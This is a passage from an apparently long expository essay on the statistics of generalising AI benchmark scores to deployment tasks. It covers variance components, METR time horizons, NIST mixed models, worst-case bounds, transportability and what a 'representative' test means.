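With $c = 10$ and $\rho = 0.4$, this comes to about four.

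All these intervals are for the average over similar families. The success rate in a single new family is much harder to predict. At $\rho = 0.4$, underlying rates vary between families with a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, so a rate near 45% in a twenty-first family would not be surprising. The firm's tickets all concern two programs, one for billing and one for ordering. If each program behaves like one family, the agent's success rate across the two could easily be 20 points above or below the generalised accuracy, even if the benchmark's designers might well have chosen both programs.

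### Variance components

The design effect separates families from tasks but leaves out repeated attempts. Generalizability theory covers all three. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed it in the 1960s and early 1970s for educational tests, where a pupil's mark depends partly on which questions come up and who marks the answers. The theory gives each such source of luck its own variance, called a variance component. For an agent's average score, a simple version is

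$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{n_F} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n_F n_T} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_F n_T n_A},$$

where $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance between families, $\sigma_T^2$ the variance between tasks in the same family and $\sigma_A^2$ the variance between attempts at the same task. The numbers below the lines are the number of families, the tasks per family and the attempts per task. More families reduce every term, but more attempts reduce only the last.

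Suppose that in the maintenance benchmark, families account for 40% of the variance of a single result, tasks within families for another 40%, and the agent's inconsistency between runs for 20%. Families then contribute 77% of the variance of the average score, because there are only 20 of them. Running every task ten times instead of once would reduce the firm's margin of error from 14.2 to 13.7 percentage points, at ten times the cost.

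Agents can be quite consistent on a given task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5-based agent that attempted software tasks which take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the uncertainty about its success rate on similar tasks therefore comes from the choice of tasks.

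Cronbach's theory also requires the evaluator to say which components count as error, and that depends on her claim. If she wants to know only how the agent does on these 100 tasks (benchmark accuracy), the families and tasks are fixed, so only the last term counts as error and the interval is 68–76%. If she wants to know how it does on families like these (generalised accuracy), all three terms count, and the same results give an interval of 58–86%.

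### NIST's statistical model

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the February publication that NIST numbers AI 800-3, estimated both accuracies for 22 language models. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). They analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models, which other fields have used for decades but few AI evaluators have taken up. In its simplest form, such a model says that

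$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i + b_j,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that language model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly, $\theta_i$ reflects the model's ability and $b_j$ the easiness of the question. The analyst treats the $b_j$ as random draws from a bell curve and estimates how wide the curve is. To get generalised accuracy, she averages $p_{ij}$ over the whole curve, including questions nobody has written.

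NIST compared the mixed model with two simpler methods. The most common method divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much too wide, because they include uncertainty from sampling questions even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. Its intervals for generalised accuracy were valid but wider than necessary. Running each question several times narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further but required extra assumptions about how difficulty varies. The common method is valid only if questions are drawn independently. On a benchmark with families, it gives intervals that are too narrow, such as the 63–81% interval in the maintenance example.

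Two systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, as some of NIST's pairs did. Suppose a second agent solves 64 of the firm's 100 benchmark tasks, against 72 for the first. If repeated runs would change that 8-point gap by no more than 6 points, the first agent is clearly better on these tasks. But suppose its lead varies across the 20 families with a standard deviation of 30 points, so that it is far ahead in some and behind in others. The standard error of the average lead is then $30/\sqrt{20}$, or 6.7 points, and the second agent could plausibly come out ahead on another 20 families. If the lead were close to 8 points in every family, the first agent would be ahead on both measures. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from a leaderboard that prints only the two averages.

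Evaluators can also use the mixed model to see where more testing would help. On average, a group of the language models scored about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models' results on the table problems varied less when they repeated a question but more from question to question. Writing new table problems would therefore improve an estimate of generalised accuracy on that part more than repeating the old ones.

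NIST's results also make it less clear which questions count as "similar". On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models. A designer who adds questions that look equally hard to her may therefore change the benchmark's difficulty for AI systems without noticing.

### METR's time horizons

Families in real benchmarks are seldom the same size, and METR's suite of software tasks is a good example of how evaluators deal with that. Kwa and colleagues used it in 2025 to introduce the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system should succeed half the time. In the current version of the model, as METR described it in March 2026, the probability that a system solves a task is

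$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, $h$ is the system's time horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit each system's results.

The suite for this version, Time Horizon 1.1, has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of between one and 20 tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 20 therefore has a total weight of about 4.5, compared with 20 if all tasks had equal weight and 1 if all families did. The square root is a compromise between treating tasks in a family as unrelated and treating them as copies. If $\rho$ were 0.4, the design effect would make a family of 20 equivalent to only 2.3 independent tasks, so METR's weights may still favour large families somewhat. Removing the weights altogether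 changed the estimated horizons by less than 10%, so this makes little difference in practice.

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. This method draws families at random from the suite with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same with the tasks inside each chosen family and the attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the spread of the estimates indicates how much the horizon might change with other families, tasks and attempts. Drawing whole families is necessary because drawing individual tasks would treat near-copies as independent evidence.

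The resulting intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's analyst tried many other defensible statistical choices, such as different curves, and most of the results stayed inside the intervals. The analyst concluded that the choice of tasks created more uncertainty than the choice of statistical model.

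One of the analyst's checks almost directly tests whether results on tested families predict results on untested ones. For each family in turn, the analyst fits the curve to all the others and compares its prediction with the system's actual results on the family left out. METR used these leave-one-family-out errors to compare its current curve with the alternatives. A curve with the same slope for every AI system predicted best, although METR's current model still fits a separate slope to each system. The firm could similarly predict results on each of its 20 families from the other 19. A large error would be a reason to be cautious about relying on the average for any single new family. But the family left out always comes from the same suite, so a small error is evidence only about families that the same process might have produced.

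A few tasks can still have a large effect. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of METR's suite, lowered the time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the model's advantage over its predecessor on the public tasks came from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how noisy results are on a small number of tasks.

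*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, makes a related criticism of the original suite. Only 14 of the suite's tasks took humans between one and four hours, the range that contained the leading systems' horizons that year. Many of these were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, and because their topics were public, a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, even unintentionally. A METR employee answered the essay's separate complaint about METR's curve by saying that other curves produce the same exponential trend. The reply does not address the shortage of tasks, which one of the original paper's authors accepted as a serious limitation. Training aimed at the tested topics would also invalidate the bootstrap, since the tested families would no longer resemble a random draw from the wider set.

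### What changed when METR enlarged its suite

In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which unintentionally tested how much its results depended on the tasks. METR reports that it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

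| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's 50% horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| An early GPT-4's 50% horizon | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for older systems and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time for horizons fell by a fifth. METR also changed the software that runs the evaluations, but its comparisons on identical tasks suggest that this explains only a small share of the difference.

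The new estimates generally lie within the old intervals, but this offers limited reassurance. As METR notes when discussing the doubling time, the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites largely overlap. Of the 228 tasks in the new suite, 155 came from the original, some of them revised. Given this overlap, the estimates should have moved much less than the intervals allow if the new tasks had come from the same source as the old ones.

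METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it added them without rigid selection criteria. It concluded that it needs to define the distribution of tasks on which it wants to measure performance. A bootstrap could not have predicted the change, because it only resamples families already in the suite.

More families of the same lengths would not have kept the suite useful for long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. When a system solves most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Tasks of different lengths may also differ in ways that human time doesn't capture. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,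 re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This pattern may hold for short tasks in general, or it may reflect the particular families METR has at those lengths, and testing new families is the only way to find out.

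*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks have to be written and marked differently from software tasks with automatic scoring, so the intervals for the older families would not have covered them, however many of those families METR had tested.

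### No failures in 300 tasks

For some work, the firm cares less about the average than about rare failures. Suppose the agent attempts 300 independent tasks and fails none of them. Its true failure rate, $f$, may still be above zero. The probability of 300 successes in a row is $(1-f)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about 1%, so the upper limit on $f$ at 95% confidence is about 1%. In general, the limit after $n$ tasks without a failure is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial of a new drug has produced no cases of some side effect. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and a single failure in 300 would raise it from 1% to about 1.6%.

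The rule depends heavily on the tasks being independent. If the 300 tasks come from 60 families of five, and tasks in a family always succeed or fail together, the firm has seen only 60 independent successes and the limit is about 5%. If the agent attempts one task 300 times, the 1% limit applies only to that task. The firm can't estimate $\rho$ from these results, because with no failures there is no variation between families to measure. It would have to take a value from other tests or assume the worst case.

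Even 300 independent tasks may include very few of the dangerous ones. If 2 in every 100 tickets touch the payment system, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 300 would include about six payment tickets. Even if all six succeeded, the failure rate on payment tickets could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the firm would need about 300 varied payment tasks, all completed successfully.

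### What the interval leaves out

The 58–86% interval depends on the success rate, the number of families and tasks, and the correlation within families. It does not account for any difference between the benchmark's source of tasks and the firm's tickets. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, distinguishes generalising to more items "drawn the same way" from generalising to other wordings, task formats and deployment conditions. The chapter treats this wider generalisation as logically prior to sampling statistics.

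Such differences can be larger than the interval. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Even a very precise estimate for monitoring would have been a poor guide to launching. Collaboration is another possible difference. METR points out that its time-horizon tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require people to work together.

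The benchmark's own results may not reveal the problem either. Suppose every bug report in the benchmark is clearer than the firm's, and that this raises the agent's success rate by 20 points in each of the 20 families. The spread between families stays the same, and so does the width of the interval. The firm would still calculate 58–86%, although the agent's success rate on the firm's equivalent tickets would be about 52%. Testing 200 more families with equally clear bug reports would narrow the interval around 72%, moving its lower end further from the correct figure.

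## The premises that carry a benchmark result to deployment tasks

The two steps from a benchmark score to the firm's tickets have names in educational testing. Michael Kane, an American theorist of measurement, calls the step to similar tasks "generalisation" and the step to performance outside the test "extrapolation". Shaw and Crisp's *Reflections on a framework for validation* (2015) applies his scheme to A levels, the British school-leaving qualifications. A physics grade is based on one year's exam questions. Generalisation extends it to every question the syllabus allows, which Kane calls the "universe of generalisation". Extrapolation extends it to a wider "target domain", which includes the physics students will meet at university or at work.

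An exam board can support generalisation by showing that its papers sample the syllabus well and contain enough questions. To support extrapolation, it has to follow students after the exam or analyse what exam questions have in common with later tasks. The strength of the inference also depends on the later task. Shaw and Crisp expect a physics grade to be more informative about a future engineer than about a future human resources consultant.

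Even specialists confuse the syllabus with the whole subject. Cambridge Assessment, where Shaw and Crisp worked, had used the term "domain competence" for several years before it emerged that the people applying it were unsure which of the two "domain" meant.

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for generalising from a benchmark: the test data must be independent of the models, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. None of these conditions concerns the firm's tickets, so extrapolating to them needs further premises. Simple algebra shows what those premises are.

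### Where the two rates can differ

Let $x$ stand for a kind of task, $w(x)$ for its share of the total weight and $p(x)$ for the agent's success rate on it. With $T$ for the target population and $B$ for the benchmark, the deployment success rate and the benchmark score are

$$R_T = \sum_x w_T(x)\,p_T(x), \qquad R_B = \sum_x w_B(x)\,p_B(x).$$

In the maintenance example, $R_B$ is $0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.60$, or 72%. The firm knows the weights for $R_T$ from its ticket log, but it doesn't know any of the success rates. Subtracting one sum from the other and rearranging gives

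$$R_T - R_B = \sum_{\text{tested}} (w_T - w_B)\,p_B + \sum_{\text{tested}} w_T\,(p_T - p_B) + \sum_{\text{untested}} w_T\,p_T.$$

The sum with $(w_T - w_B)$ is the effect of a different mix of tasks. If each ticket counts once, this effect is $-0.14$, and the firm can calculate it without running the agent again. The sum with $(p_T - p_B)$ is the effect of the agent doing better or worse on the firm's bug fixes and upgrades than on the benchmark's. The last sum is the contribution of the kinds of task the benchmark leaves out.

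A difference between $p_T$ and $p_B$ can arise in four ways, which the following invented figures for bug fixes keep apart.

| Bug fixes counted | Judge | Success rate | Premise if the rate matched the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the benchmark | Automated tests | 80% | |
| All those the designers could have included | Automated tests | 74% | Selection unrelated to success |
| The firm's own, this quarter | Automated tests | 62% | Exchangeability |
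| The firm's own, this quarter | The firm's maintainers | 50% | Same success standard |
| The firm's own, next quarter | The firm's maintainers | 47% | Stability |

If all four premises hold, $p_T$ equals $p_B$ for every tested kind. If the firm also knows the weights and the benchmark covers every kind that has weight in the target, the firm can calculate its deployment success rate from the benchmark results alone. These six premises are sufficient but not necessary. For example, an unusually hard selection of tasks and an unusually lenient marking rule could cancel out, but the firm would need evidence of both to rely on this.

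### What would support or defeat each premise

The weights are the easiest to check. The firm counts the tickets in its log over a stated period and has two people independently sort a sample of them by kind. The premise fails if the log omits a lot of work or if the two people often disagree. If a tenth of all tickets were unclear requests misfiled as bug fixes, the contribution of the tested kinds to the deployment success rate would fall from 0.58 to 0.50.

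Selection can distort a score even if the designers never look at a system's results. Suppose they collect 100 bug fixes, of which the agent would solve 70, and drop 20 because automated tests for them would be too hard to write. If the agent would have solved only 6 of those 20, it solves 64 of the remaining 80, and its success rate rises from 70% to 80%. A random draw from a published list, made before anyone ran a system, is good evidence that selection had no such effect. The premise fails if designers removed tasks because AI systems could already do them, as the Remote Labor Index did with writing projects. It also fails if a developer trained its agent on the tested tasks but not on others like them.

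Coverage requires the benchmark to include tasks of every kind that has weight in the target. The firm could support this premise by sorting a random sample of tickets into the benchmark's kinds and finding that every ticket fits one. The premise fails in the example because the benchmark's kinds cover only 80% of tickets and 50% of hours.

The firm can't fix this by redefining its kinds of task. If it files everything under "maintenance", the benchmark covers all of its tickets, but it has little reason to expect the agent to have the same success rate on the tickets as on the benchmark. If it treats every ticket as a separate kind, it no longer has to assume that success rates carry over between tasks of the same kind, but the benchmark covers none of its tickets. Useful kinds are broad enough to appear in both the benchmark and the tickets, but narrow enough that the tasks within each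 kind are about equally hard for the agent.

Exchangeability is the premise that the agent has the same expected success rate on the benchmark's bug fixes as on the firm's, and likewise for upgrades. The most direct evidence for it is a run on a random sample of the firm's own tickets. Bug reports of similar length and repairs of similar size are weaker evidence, because tasks can match on both and differ in other ways. A difference that clearly affects success, such as better bug reports in the benchmark, makes the premise false. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (2022) gives a reason for caution about the premise, reporting that new methods often do worse than expected even on datasets similar to the benchmarks in their own papers.

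To check the success standard, the firm can ask its maintainers to judge the agent's benchmark repairs. If 48 of 60 repairs pass the tests but the maintainers would accept only 36, the success rate on bug fixes is 60% by the firm's standard. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply similar reasoning to WeatherBench, a weather forecasting benchmark. Policymakers can use its scores to choose a forecasting model only if the scores reflect the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts.

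Stability matters because the evidence is always collected before the work it is used to predict. The firm's claim covers tickets from January to March 2027, but the vendor ran the benchmark earlier. Steady results over several past months would support the premise, as would a contract that fixes the model version. A model update, a new billing program or a change in which tickets staff send to the agent could each make it false.

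### Worst-case bounds

The firm knows only that the agent's success rate on requests that need clarification is between 0 and 100%, but that is enough to calculate limits on the deployment success rate. Economists call these worst-case bounds, and Charles Manski developed them around 1990 for problems such as surveys in which some people don't answer.

When tasks are weighted by number of tickets, bug fixes contribute $0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.40$ and upgrades contribute $0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.18$, for a total of 0.58. The unclear requests add between 0, if the agent fails on all of them, and 0.20, if it succeeds on all of them. When tasks are weighted by hours, the tested kinds of task contribute 0.35, and the unclear requests could add up to 0.50.

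| Weights | Tested kinds | Untested kind | Deployment success rate | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 0.58 | 0 to 0.20 | 58–78% | about 47–89% |
| Hours | 0.35 | 0 to 0.50 | 35–85% | about 28–92% |

The ranges in the last column allow for the small number of tested families, again assuming a correlation of 0.4 within families. Testing more families of bug fixes and upgrades would narrow these ranges, but at most to the width of the ranges beside them. Only information about the unclear requests can reduce the remaining 20 or 50 points.

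The range by hours also assumes that success within a kind of task does not depend on the task's length. If the agent closes 80% of bug fixes, but the ones it fails take up half the hours that staff spend on bug fixes, its success rate on bug fixes is only 50% by hours, and the lower limit drops from 35% to 27.5%. The agents METR tested succeed less often on longer tasks, so this assumption is doubtful for real agents. If both the benchmark and the ticket log record how long people need for each task, the firm can avoid the problem by treating long and short bug fixes as different kinds.

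Even wide bounds can settle a decision. If an agent pays for itself at 45% of tickets, it would be worth buying at any rate from 47% to 89%, provided that the other premises hold. If the firm needs 70%, these bounds don't settle the decision. The firm could narrow the range by assuming that the agent does no better on unclear requests than on upgrades, which caps the rate on unclear requests at 60% and gives a range of 58–70% by tickets. That assumption is plausible, since the agent has to work out what is wanted as well as do the work, but the benchmark provides no evidence for it.

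The bounds allow for the worst case only on the untested kind of task. They depend on the premise that the agent will succeed on 80% of the firm's bug fixes and 60% of its upgrades. Without that premise, the benchmark results would be compatible with any deployment success rate from 0 to 100%.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

To reweight the benchmark results to its own mix of tickets, the firm multiplies each result by $w_T(x)/w_B(x)$, which is 0.83 for a bug fix and 0.75 for an upgrade. The reweighted successes make up 0.58 of all tickets, and dividing by the coverage of 0.8 gives a success rate of 72.5% on the tickets of tested kinds. This is close to the original 72%, but the benchmark score would hold for all the firm's tickets only if the agent also succeeded on 70% of the unclear requests, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

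The benchmark has no results on unclear requests, so reweighting cannot account for them. Having only a few such results would help little. If 2 of the benchmark's 100 tasks were unclear requests, each would represent 10% of the firm's tickets after reweighting, and one lucky success would raise the estimated success rate by 10 percentage points.

Reweighting also fails if the records omit a feature that affects success. Suppose that 54 of the benchmark's 60 bug reports are clear and six are vague, and that the agent solves 46 of the clear ones and two of the vague ones, for a total of 48, or 80%. At the firm, only 40% of bug reports are clear. Even if the agent does as well on each kind as it did on the benchmark, it will solve only 54% of the firm's bug reports. The deployment success rate by tickets then lies between 45% and 65%, so it could be well below the supposed worst case of 58%.

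If both the benchmark and the log recorded clarity, the firm could split bug fixes into two kinds by clarity, and reweighting would give the correct 54%. Otherwise, reweighting by kind still gives 80%.

### Transportability and doubly robust estimation

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who study cause and effect, worked out formally when researchers can carry a causal result from one population to another. Suppose a medical trial in one city finds that a treatment works better for younger people, and doctors in a second city with older residents want to know its effect there. If the cities differ only in age, they can weight the effects for each age group by the ages in the second city:

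$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $do(x)$ means someone imposes treatment $x$, $z$ is age, and the star marks the second city. For the firm, the treatment is giving a ticket to the agent, and $z$ is the kind of ticket. The calculation is the same as reweighting.

The theory of transportability gives researchers a way to decide which features to record. They draw a diagram of what causes what, called a selection diagram, and mark every variable whose causes or mechanism may differ between the two populations. From the diagram, they can work out whether any formula will give the result for the target. If only the kind of ticket and the clarity of the report are marked, the firm can record both features and reweight the benchmark results. If success itself is marked, perhaps because the firm's programs confuse the agent in unrecorded ways, the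 firm needs success data from its own tickets. This assumes that the diagram is correct and, in particular, that every unmarked variable works the same way in both populations.

Partial answers are also possible. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, shows that under mild causal assumptions, data from a source population can narrow the possible best predictions in the target without fully determining the best one. The worst-case bounds similarly narrow the range of possible values for the firm's success rate.

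In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi makes a more basic objection to strategies that econometricians have proposed for this problem. He argues that they require so much knowledge of the target population that researchers could find the effect from that knowledge alone, a problem known as the extrapolator's circle. The objection applies only weakly to reweighting by kind, because the firm can count its tickets without running the agent. It applies much more strongly to exchangeability, because the most direct test is to run the agent on the firm's own bug fixes, which already measures the rate the firm wants to know. However, the firm can run a check that is smaller than a full study. Fifteen tickets would give a very imprecise success rate, but they would probably be enough to reveal a fall from 80% to 40%.

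Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a method that corrects for differences between source and target in two ways at once. They consider an evaluator who wants to know how the users of a chatbot would rate its answers, but who has ratings only from crowdworkers. The workers may be younger than the users, and some may decline to rate sensitive answers. The evaluator could train a model to predict ratings from the recorded features of raters and answers, and apply it to the users. Or she could give more weight to ratings from people who resemble the users, and to the kinds of rating that workers often skip. The method combines the two. In simplified form, the estimate is

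$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t} \hat\mu(W_i) + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s} \hat\alpha_j\,\bigl[Y_j - \hat\mu(W_j)\bigr],$$

where $N_t$ is the number of target cases, $N_s$ the number of source cases, $W$ the recorded features, $\hat\mu$ the predicted rating, $Y$ the actual rating and $\hat\alpha$ the weight. The first part is the average prediction for the target. The second part corrects it by the prediction errors on the source cases, weighted to resemble the target.

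The firm could use the same formula for its bug fixes and upgrades, with success or failure in place of ratings. Suppose its model wrongly predicts 90% success on both. On the benchmark, the predictions are too high by 10 percentage points for bug fixes and 30 for upgrades. Weighted by the firm's mix of the two, the average error is 17.5 points, and subtracting it from 90% gives the correct 72.5%. If the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, the errors average zero within each kind of task, so the correction is still zero. Statisticians call such methods doubly robust because the estimate is sound if either the predictions or the weights are good.

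To improve the predictions, Guerdan and colleagues also asked a language model to rate answers as if it were a person with given characteristics. On simulated and partly simulated data, the method's confidence intervals remained reliable at higher levels of sampling bias than those of existing methods, which assume that ratings are missing purely at random.

Like those methods, theirs assumes no "concept drift", meaning that cases with the same recorded features have the same distribution of ratings in the source and the target. For the firm, this is the exchangeability premise again. Getting either the predictions or the weights right does not help if nobody recorded whether the bug reports were clear, and the method cannot correct for unclear requests if the benchmark contains none.

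### When two sound studies do not combine

A firm is unlikely to find evidence for all six premises in one study. A vendor may publish the benchmark results, while a university group measures how well maintainers catch bad repairs. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that good support for each of two inferences does not automatically support the combination of them. He writes this as

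$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1),$$

where $\mathrm{Warr}(C)$ means that the evidence for inference $C$ is good enough for its intended use, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ means making inference $C_1$ and then $C_2$.

Before joining two studies, Reynolds would have evaluators compare five fields at the point where one study ends and the other begins:

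- Object: what someone evaluated. A model, the same model with a database, and a document that a person has reviewed are three different objects.
- Population: the rule that decides which cases count.
- Conditions: the prompts, tools, databases and instructions to reviewers.
- Outcome: what the evaluators recorded, such as a correct answer or a defect that remains after review.
- Period: the dates and system versions that the result covers.

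If a field doesn't match, the evaluator needs separate evidence to bridge the difference.

One of his hypothetical examples comes from legal research. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given all the necessary texts. In the other, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos drafted by an application that searches for its own sources. Someone who combined these results, assuming that the lawyers catch 99% of all errors, would expect about one defective memo in 1,000. But suppose the application overlooks an essential precedent in 20% of cases and the lawyers' instructions don't tell them to search for missing ones. One memo in five is then defective, although both studies are correct, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the review study covered only fabricated citations.

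Reynolds points to a similar mistake by real vendors of legal research tools, who advertised their products as free of hallucinations because the products drew on authoritative databases. One vendor promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". When Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters product also gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

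Two studies can match on all five fields and still give a wrong answer together. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ whether its draft has a defect and $Z$ whether a defect remains after review. The probability that the firm needs is

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B).$$

A study of reviewers usually provides $P(Z \mid D)$, which averages over systems. Reynolds suggests that systems with high scores might mostly omit precedents, which reviewers find hard to notice, while systems with low scores mostly invent citations, which are easy to catch. In an invented example, a high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts in 100 and a low-scoring one produces 40. Reviewers catch 6 of the 10 and 39 of the 40, or 90% overall. Applying that average to each system predicts that one defective draft will get past reviewers from the high-scoring system and four from the low-scoring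 one. The actual numbers are four and one, so a firm that relied on the prediction would choose the worse system.

Comparing the five fields is mostly clerical, but noticing that reviewers miss one system's errors more often requires knowledge of the work. The evaluator could also treat the type of defect as part of the outcome, and the mismatch would then show up in the comparison of fields. Reynolds accepts that the line between the two failures depends on how finely the evaluator describes the studies.

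Kane's framework already requires all this, as Reynolds acknowledges. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) describes validation as evaluating whether an argument is coherent and complete, and whether its inferences and assumptions are plausible. By that standard, an argument that leaves out the assumption that two studies concern the same outcome is incomplete. Reynolds adds that Kane's advice to look for the weakest link in a chain presupposes that the links form a chain. When different organisations produce the studies and someone else assembles them later, that is the first thing to check, and his list of fields gives evaluators a systematic way to do it.

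The reply is convincing within its limits, but it leaves the value of Reynolds's proposal to be tested in practice. He suggests comparing the decisions and error detection of evaluators who use his audit with those of evaluators who don't. He has not yet run this comparison, and the results in his worked legal case are hypothetical.

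## How benchmark tasks are chosen and which work they cover

Two of the six premises, selection and coverage, depend on how the designers chose the benchmark's tasks. Designers often answer doubts about both by calling their benchmark "representative". In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) repeat an earlier description of the term as a "suitcase word", because people pack many meanings into it. Four of those meanings matter for the firm's tickets, and they support different conclusions.

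### Four meanings of "representative"

Suppose the firm builds its own test of 100 tasks from last year's log, which holds 500 bug fixes, 300 upgrades and 200 requests that need clarification.

| Meaning | How the firm chooses 100 tickets | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | A computer picks any 100 of the 1,000 | An estimate for the whole log, with a margin of error |
| Matching known proportions | Staff pick 50 bug fixes, 30 upgrades and 20 unclear requests | An estimate with the right weights, if the chosen tickets of each kind are like the rest |
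| Covering every kind | Staff pick about 33 tickets of each kind | A rough success rate for each kind, on the same condition |
| Typical in experts' judgement | Engineers pick 100 tickets that look ordinary to them | The conclusion that such tickets occur |

Only the random draw protects the firm against bias from features that nobody recorded. For example, vague bug reports may be harder for the agent. A random sample will contain roughly the same share of them as the log does, even if nobody at the firm has thought about vagueness. The remaining error is due to chance, and with 100 tickets it will usually be less than 10 percentage points.

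Matching the proportions sets how much each kind of task counts, but staff can still choose which tasks to include within each kind. In 1948, American pollsters wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would defeat President Truman, partly because their interviewers questioned too many Republicans. The interviewers had quotas for features such as sex and age but could choose whom to question within them. The pollsters also stopped polling weeks before the vote, which probably added to the error. An engineer who has to find 50 bug fixes may similarly choose the ones with tidy records.

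Covering every kind of case is the best choice when a rare kind matters. Bergman and colleagues give the example of a program that must detect hate speech wherever people speak Portuguese. A random sample of social media posts would come mostly from Brazil and contain mostly ordinary speech, so it would provide little evidence about hate speech in Angola or Mozambique. It could also miss differences in meaning, such as that of "bicha", which means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. The evaluator therefore needs enough examples from each community, whatever its size. However, a plain average over such a test would no longer estimate the program's accuracy on all posts.

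These meanings are compatible. If the firm draws tickets at random within each kind, it gets a sound estimate for every kind and can weight those estimates to get an overall figure. This requires a log of tickets, and designers without one usually rely on experts' judgement.

### Content validity

By the most common definition, a test has content validity if its questions adequately sample the knowledge or work it claims to cover. Experts judge whether each question belongs to that domain and whether the questions together represent it. Psychologists argued for decades over how much these judgements are worth, because the people who wrote exams and hiring tests seldom had anything better to rely on.

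In 1975 the American psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a way to put such judgements into numbers for hiring tests. Each member of a panel says whether an exercise is essential to the job, and the exercise's content validity ratio is

$$\mathrm{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2},$$

where $N$ is the size of the panel and $n_e$ the number who call the exercise essential. If nine of ten engineers do so, the ratio is 0.8. The weakness of the ratio is that it applies only to exercises someone has written. A test for maintenance engineers could have high ratios throughout and contain nothing about unclear requests.

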